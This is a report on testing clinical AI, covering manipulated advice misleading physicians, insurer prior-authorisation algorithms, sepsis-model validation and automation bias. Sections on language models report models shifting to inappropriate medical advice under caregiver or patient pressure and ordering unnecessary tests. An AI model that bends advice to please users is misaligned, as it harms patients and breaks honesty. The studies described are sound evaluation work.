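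It would be risky to count on doctors to notice. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received written cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions, along with AI advice on each case. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, 49.4% of the physicians' targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned with good care. Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

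The gap of 47 percentage points differs from the misleading rate m because the comparison group also had advice, which may have prevented some mistakes. The rate depends on what the physicians would have done alone. If 2% of their unaided decisions would have been harmful, m would be at least 0.48, and if 20% would have been, at least 0.37. Either figure is high, though these were written cases, and a real intensive care unit has colleagues and changing test results that might expose bad advice. But unlike ordinary errors, which often point in different directions, steered advice can push every decision towards the same product or treatment, so software that is right for most patients could still do a lot of harm.

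### Algorithms that help to approve or refuse payment

Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment for it to be covered. A refusal is formally a decision about money, but many patients can't afford treatment without the insurer. Software could be good at judging whether a request meets the insurer's coverage rules but bad at judging the clinical question of whether the patient needs the treatment.

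nH Predict, software from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, has a different target. It uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that its Medicare Advantage plans used the estimates to end payment while patients still needed care. These plans are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth says that the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

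Past stays are a questionable measure of need, since they also depend on what insurers were willing to pay for. Using a typical stay as a limit adds to the problem, because if the estimate were the median, half of similar patients would have stayed longer. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the software's estimates, which would leave little room for those patients.

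The 90% error rate that the families' lawyers attribute to the software is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed. The lawyers themselves say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. Many patients with good cases may also never have appealed.

The US government is testing algorithmic review in traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A private company reviews the requests in each state, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) encourages these companies to use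 AI. The six states have 6.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

#### The case for reviewing care

Medicare does pay for a lot of care with minimal benefit, up to $5.8 billion worth in 2022 according to an official estimate cited in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026). Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, are one example. The research organisation KFF found that their average price per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (Financial Express). They accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationally on the services WISeR covers.

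Refusing a useless procedure also spares the patient its risks. WISeR excludes emergencies and applies Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites an evaluation of prior authorisation for routine ambulance trips, which found no increase in deaths even though reviewers turned down some requests.

#### Who gains from a refusal

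CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS argues that this rewards accuracy, because a company gets nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal and must bear the cost of reviewing any resubmitted request. But CMS's own actuary warned that companies keeping up to 25% of the savings had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

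When few wrong refusals are overturned on appeal, a company paid a share of the savings earns nearly as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the company keeps 20% of the savings, so it earns $200 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. If one in ten wrongly refused patients gets the decision overturned, the company earns an average of $180 per wrong refusal, before the cost of further reviews.

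Experience with private Medicare plans suggests that appeals would be rare. A government inspector general found that patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of refusals, although 75% of appeals succeeded, according to the inspector general's 2018 report, cited in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. CMS can also cut a company's pay for poor quality, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company could make up for a 10% cut with about 11% more paid refusals.

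#### What the early figures can settle

Figures on refusals are incomplete and vary widely between states:

- Records that EFF obtained from CMS show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved.
- In Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports from the Washington Post.
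- In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it was approving about 80% of cases. It had logged 45,000 since May and dismissed about 22% of them, so the approval rate presumably covers only the cases it decided.

In Texas, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first. If the first result were final, the patients in those 22 cases would also go without approval. The initial results were not necessarily all errors, since the first stage may only have been picking out requests for a closer look.

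By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of prior authorisation requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. That figure covers many kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so a higher refusal rate could be appropriate for those services.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, relative to other states, epidural steroid injections for pain fell by 15.0% and use of the other services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services not yet subject to approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused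 the fall. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

Some of the harm came from delay. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to gain approval. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. These administrative failures could have happened even if the software had been perfectly accurate.

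Independent clinicians could check whether the refusals were right by judging a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing which were which. They would need to report results for skin substitutes and pain injections separately, since a combined average can hide poor results for one of them. Skin substitutes account for most of the money, but Knowles describes an 83-year-old man with severe back pain whose doctors requested an injection three times and were refused each time.

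Congress has not settled the matter. The Senate voted against considering a repeal in July 2026, and in November the programme was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11. CMS could change the incentive without ending the pilot by paying the WISeR companies for the cost of their reviews, as it already pays its regular claims contractors, and keeping the software and coverage rules as they are. If refusals then fell, the pay formula probably caused some of the earlier ones.

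## Testing accuracy on the patients it will serve

An algorithm that predicts the right quantity may still predict it badly for a particular hospital's patients. Published accuracy depends partly on where it was measured: how common the disease was, which scanners and laboratory machines the hospital used, how staff kept records, how early doctors started treatment, and what other illnesses the patients had. The same software may be more or less accurate at a hospital that differs in any of these ways.

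### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the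 model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan and got 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Much of the gap probably arose because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers counted different things as a success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also left out scores that rose only after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order can be correct without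 being useful. Dutta and colleagues cite another evaluation in which AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A 2026 meta-analysis, described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found that the model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models.

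### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had all retrained the model this way. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

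| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But no single threshold would suit all four health systems. Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

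The two systems with lower AUROCs were large referral centres, where sepsis more often began after the patient had left the emergency department. The researchers suggest that these cases are harder to predict because the patients are already very ill in other ways.

Some models do perform well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch at four community sites and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. But a hospital cannot reliably tell beforehand whether the model it has bought will perform well on its own patients.

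### When a disease becomes ten times rarer

Suppose two hospitals use a model with Oregon's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 88%. Among the patients it evaluates, 10% have sepsis at one hospital and 1% at the other.

| Per 10,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 600 | 60 |
| False flags | 1,080 | 1,188 |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 5% |
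| Flags per true case | 2.8 | 20.8 |

The second hospital has a tenth as many true cases to find but still has to deal with three-quarters as many flags. There is a short way to do this calculation for any prevalence:

**odds that a flag is right = odds of disease × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)**

Here the last term is 0.60/0.12, or 5. Odds of disease of 1 to 9 therefore become 5 to 9, a probability of 36%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, a probability of 5%.

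The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they often don't. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's flags were correct, because the model was better at recognising patients without sepsis there. The calculation is good enough to rule out buying a model that would clearly perform badly, but the hospital still has to check how many of its own flags are correct.

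### Fixing the intended use

Before looking at any results, the hospital should write down which patients the algorithm is for, when its output will arrive, what staff will do in response, which threshold will trigger an alert and how reviewers will decide whether a patient had the disease. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily pick the combination that makes the algorithm look best.

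Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, using three established definitions of sepsis. The same 198,494 encounters included 5,832 sepsis cases under the definition used to train the model, but 3,881 and 2,366 under the other two. AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. Under the definition used in training, AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below patients who did. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should base its plans on the 0.75 figure.

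### Silent-mode testing

In silent-mode testing, the algorithm runs on live patients but nobody treating them sees its output. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 stored its scores in the record from March to August 2024 while the hospitals were deciding whether to use it.

Hiding the alerts from clinicians during the test keeps the algorithm from influencing its own results. Under a common definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it appears to have predicted. The alerts were live in the four-system study, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

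Running the algorithm on live data also tests its connection to the hospital's records. Old records may include results that staff entered hours late, which the algorithm would not have had at the time. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match each of the model's inputs to a local equivalent, and they took a blank oxygen field to mean that the patient was breathing room air. In a hospital where nurses record oxygen treatment only in their notes, the same rule would make some very sick patients look healthier than they are.

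The test should run until it has enough cases. With 100 sepsis cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, collecting 100 cases takes about 3,300 patients.

### Discrimination and calibration

A hospital should calculate AUROC twice, once on all scores and once on only those from before clinicians appeared to suspect the disease. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Keeping only scores from before cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop. Doctors may therefore have begun to worry about many of these patients around the time the score rose.

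Calibration needs its own check because a version 2 score can be mistaken for a probability, though a score of 60 out of 100 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, whatever the threshold. A simple remedy is to group the silent scores into bands, calculate the percentage of patients in each band who developed sepsis, and give staff those percentages.

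The same study calculated net benefit and found the model worth using only at low threshold probabilities, where a false alarm does little harm. The model would therefore suit an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside much better than one that starts antibiotics.

### Subgroups at the working threshold

A model can have a high AUROC in a group of patients whose cases its alerts mostly miss. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it locally and with a threshold of 25. AUROC was higher for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), but at that threshold the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, against 67% in the older one. The younger patients' scores were in roughly the right order, but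 most of those with sepsis scored too low to set off an alert.

Among older patients, by contrast, the model wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% in the youngest group. The hospitals could consider a separate threshold for each age group, although the youngest group had only 54 cases, too few to set its threshold precisely.

Sensitivity varied less by race, from 57% to 63%. The four-system study also found no large differences by race, sex or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was. However, both studies counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss would be counted as not having it, and the model's failure to flag them would be scored as correct. Reviewers could check for this by reading the charts of patients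 who deteriorated or died without a sepsis diagnosis.

### Alerts per true case

Positive predictive value can make an algorithm's alert workload look much lighter than it is when the algorithm scores the same patient many times. In the Boston study, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about 6 false alarms for each true one. That calculation uses only each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. But clinicians get alerts one at a time and can't know which score will be the highest. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, they counted 24 false alarms for each true one, and AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

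Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours. Their model was trained locally, but they also used a different method of calculation, so we can't credit the whole difference to local training.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can mute a later correct one, so a test that leaves out the muting rule doesn't measure the accuracy of the system patients will get.

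Converting the ratio to a daily count helps managers ask who will see the flagged patients and what other work those staff will put off. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms, and would have flagged about 21% of encounters. That is roughly 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. About 29 of them had sepsis, and about 6 other patients with sepsis would have gone unflagged each day.

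### Failure modes in clinical terms

Staff need to know which patients an algorithm misses, because knowing only that it misses 40% of cases doesn't help them much. Version 2, for example, gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until the laboratory has returned a complete blood count. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, depending partly on how quickly each hospital drew and processed blood.

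Wong and colleagues left these cases out of their accuracy figures. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, since the patients are already septic when they arrive. But the hospital should tell triage nurses that a missing alert is not evidence against sepsis until the blood count is back.

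Reading the charts of missed cases and a sample of false alarms will usually turn up more entries for the list. Each entry should name the person who will watch for the problem and describe a patient in terms the ward can plan for, such as "A patient whose alert we muted this morning gets worse this afternoon."

### Why language models need a separate test

A language model's advice can change with the wording of the request, even if the patient's condition is the same, whereas a sepsis model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data.

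Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested whether a caregiver's preferences change the advice that language models give. They used 450 cases in which a caregiver asked about an older parent, a child or an animal, and varied what the caregiver wanted while keeping the medical facts fixed. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Most of them answered a neutral first question appropriately about nine times in ten. Among the cases that began with appropriate advice, the share in which the advice became inappropriate within five turns was 10 to 51 percentage points higher when the caregiver preferred a worse option than when the conversation was neutral.

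A test that asked only one question would have missed most of these failures. With Claude Sonnet 5, 7% of the initially good cases went wrong in the first reply to a caregiver with a poor preference, 42% had gone wrong after one follow-up, and 70% had gone wrong by the fifth turn. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern because another language model judged the answers and two medical trainees checked only 60 conversations.

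Models give in to pressure from patients more often for some requests than for others. In *SycoEval-EM*, simulated emergency patients pushed for care they did not need, and models gave in to 44% of requests for a CT scan, compared with 27% of requests for opioids. *SycoEval-EM* attributes the difference to the harms of an unnecessary scan being delayed and easy to overlook. The study came out in January 2026, so its models date from 2025 or earlier.

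Missing context causes a different kind of error. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 cases. The models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the possible diagnoses, which doctors do early in a case, when they know least. Doctors get the missing information by asking questions. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a study in which models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted replies to real patient messages. The models tended to offer a diagnosis or treatment without asking questions first.

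### Over-testing by language models

A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* measured the cost of this tendency. Researchers gave language models 200 anonymised notes from US outpatient and emergency visits, asked for a care plan, and priced the tests and referrals at Medicare rates. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports that the 20 general-purpose models recommended an average of $314 of care per visit, compared with $97 in the physicians' own plans. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Four systems built for medicine recommended care that was no less expensive, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

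Much of the excess came from visits at which the doctor had ordered no tests. These made up two-thirds of all visits, and the models added tests, often a routine set of blood tests, to between 45% and 79% of them. These patients are less likely to be ill, so a larger share of their positive results will be false, as in the sepsis example.

Some of the extra care was appropriate. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The rest was not necessarily waste, but the physicians had the advantage of seeing the patients, while the models had only the notes. The wording of the instructions also affected cost. With the most frugal instructions, the models' plans cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians', down from 3.2 times, according to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?*.

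Models showed much more restraint in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit wrote 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations by Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary care. For each recommendation, ten scenarios called for withholding care and five for providing it. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered every scenario three times. UA.News' *Study in Israel* reports that they recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of answers to the first kind of scenario and wrongly withheld care in 0.6% of answers to the second.

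Two recommendations account for nearly nine-tenths of the unnecessary care. The models suggested needless electrocardiograms in 28.3% of the relevant answers and needless ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules in 42.8%. Without those two topics, the rate of unnecessary care would have been below 1%. US specialist bodies disagree about when to scan such nodules, so some of the recommendations counted as errors may follow a reasonable guideline. But according to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), one model recommended the unnecessary test in less than 10% of the same disputed cases and another in 80%.

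The two studies are compatible because each *Annals* scenario concerned a single intervention that a well-known campaign had already discussed, whereas a request for a whole care plan gives a model many chances to add something. A hospital whose doctors will ask for whole plans should expect results closer to those in *NEJM AI*. Published summaries of both studies omit the model versions, so applying either figure to a particular product is risky.

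During a local test, the hospital should keep the model version, the standing instructions and the parts of the record that the model can read the same, since changing any of them could change the advice. Testers can then repeat each case several times, reword the request, remove one important fact, and press for an unnecessary scan over several turns. Some cases should have "do nothing" as the right answer, and reviewers should count unnecessary and missed care separately. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital has to run the test again, even if the product's name and screen stay the same.

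## Measuring how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

A hospital that has tested an algorithm on its own patients knows roughly how often the advice will be right. It still has to estimate how its clinicians will respond to the advice, as measured by the correction rate c and the misleading rate m. Researchers have measured these rates in experiments, often by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Estimates of m range from about zero to about 0.75, depending on who received the advice, what kind of mistake it contained and how it appeared on the screen.

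### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The usual benchmark is a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on the BI-RADS scale, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right in all ten practice cases and wrong in 12 of the 40 cases that followed.

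| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Highest plausible m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.75 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.69 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.45 |

It is easy to mistake the figures of about 80% for the radiologists' unaided accuracy. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) makes clear that they come from cases in which the suggestion was right. The experiment had no unaided reading, so m has to be estimated. If wrong advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then:

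**m = 1 − (accuracy with wrong advice)/(unaided accuracy)**

Right advice presumably didn't make anyone less accurate, so each group's unaided accuracy was probably no higher than its accuracy with right suggestions. Using the accuracy with right suggestions in place of unaided accuracy gives the upper limits in the last column. If all three groups would have been right 60% of the time without advice, m would be 0.67, 0.59 and 0.24. Both sets of estimates assume that the cases with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

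The correction rate, c, also depends on the radiologists' unaided accuracy, which is unknown. If that accuracy were 60%, c would be about 0.49 for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.56 for the very experienced ones. Wrong advice would then sway the inexperienced group more easily than right advice would, while the reverse would be true of the very experienced group. But the very experienced group had only five radiologists, and a higher unaided accuracy would lower their c and raise their m.

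### Missed findings and false alarms

Clinicians may respond differently to software that misses a disease and software that raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study of a commercial product, published in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged them again six weeks later with the software marking suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, which implies an m of roughly 0.45. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked at those images slightly less intently than when they read alone.

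Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, so false prompts did not have this effect. One possible reason is that a false prompt, unlike a missing prompt, came with a score and gave the reader something to check. Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That would explain both changes and mean that wrong advice caused only part of the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

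False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without software. In cases where the software marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These net changes imply an m of about 0.63, 0.22 and zero, respectively.

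A clinic should therefore estimate m separately for missed findings and false alarms, since its staff may handle one well and the other badly.

### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Wrong advice can mislead trained physicians as well as beginners. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

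Physicians given recommendations with no inserted errors named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians given some recommendations with errors. The difference was 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's recommendations had errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large, or 29 to 37 points. This puts m at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4.

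The physicians in that figure could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did, so m was probably higher among those who read the flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat, but not enough.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the algorithm

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians notice bad advice once they have seen how enough patients fared. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

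The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of those labelled less sensitive. With 30 patients in each group, this difference would lead to about five fewer recoveries in the less sensitive group. Physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50. They rated it at 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group.

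The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. A typical participant gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and so saw how only about three of them did without it. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians still failed to realise it.

Real doctors know much more about their patients than a label, and might spot a bad classification more easily. But their feedback is slower and less complete, since many patients never come back. A clinic shouldn't assume that m will fall as doctors gain experience with the software.

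### A direct measurement of both rates

The most useful studies record what each clinician decides alone, then show the algorithm's own advice and record the final decision. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The advice came from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers, then displays the passages it used.

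In 171 decisions, CORA was right and the physician had been wrong. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of them, so c was 0.64. In 48 decisions, CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, so m was 0.35. The formula from the earlier section predicted a 12.6-point rise in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%.

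Nobody answered the questions twice without advice, so some corrections may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from the advice. The estimate of m is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.49) because it is based on 48 decisions.

### Advice that clinicians reject or never open

Under-reliance is ignoring or not consulting advice that would have improved the decision. In the CORA study, physicians kept a wrong answer in 36% of the cases where they were shown correct advice. The endoscopists in the earlier Barrett's oesophagus study did so in 64%. A hospital concerned only with automation bias could easily miss these cases, because patient records look the same whether a doctor ignored good advice or never had any.

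The same people can trust advice too much and too little. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each, with a recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted 50% of them, and they rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They made these errors even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right and lost points when they had misjudged it. These percentages aren't c and m, because the study didn't record what participants would have decided without advice.

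Dismissing an alert is under-reliance only if the alert was right. The Boston sepsis test in the previous section had 24 false alarms for each true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually be correct. But she may stop reading them. If she ignores true and false alerts alike, c and m both fall to zero, and the software interrupts her without helping patients.

Clinicians may also stop opening software that gives good advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the software. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional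 hour on shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and workload. Patients who arrive late in a shift may also differ from earlier ones, and novelty wearing off could explain some of the fall over four weeks. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

If clinicians open the advice in a share u of cases, and those cases are typical, the change in accuracy is u(cB − mC). At 30% use, patients would get less than half the benefit they got at 68%. Assuming typical cases may be too pessimistic, since SHAKED's users used it more often for radiology consultations, where they may have needed it most.

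Time pressure can have a different effect when the advice is already on the screen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment, trained pathology experts relied more on the software's suggestions when they had to work quickly. Clinicians who might neglect an optional tool when busy may therefore rely too heavily on a built-in one.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

Some design choices make clinicians more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If a design raises both c and m by an amount d, accuracy changes by d(B − C), where B − C is the algorithm's accuracy minus the clinician's. More deference therefore helps if the algorithm is more accurate than the clinician and harms if it is less accurate.

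Showing the advice first seems to be a design of this kind. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first. In both groups, the software then compared the two analyses, listed agreements and disagreements, and invited discussion.

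| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their own analysis first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two AI arrangements could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

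The AI outscored the physicians by 12 points here, so more deference should have helped. But average scores can't show what happened when the model was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated those cases in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* and found that both physicians and members of the public did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgment.

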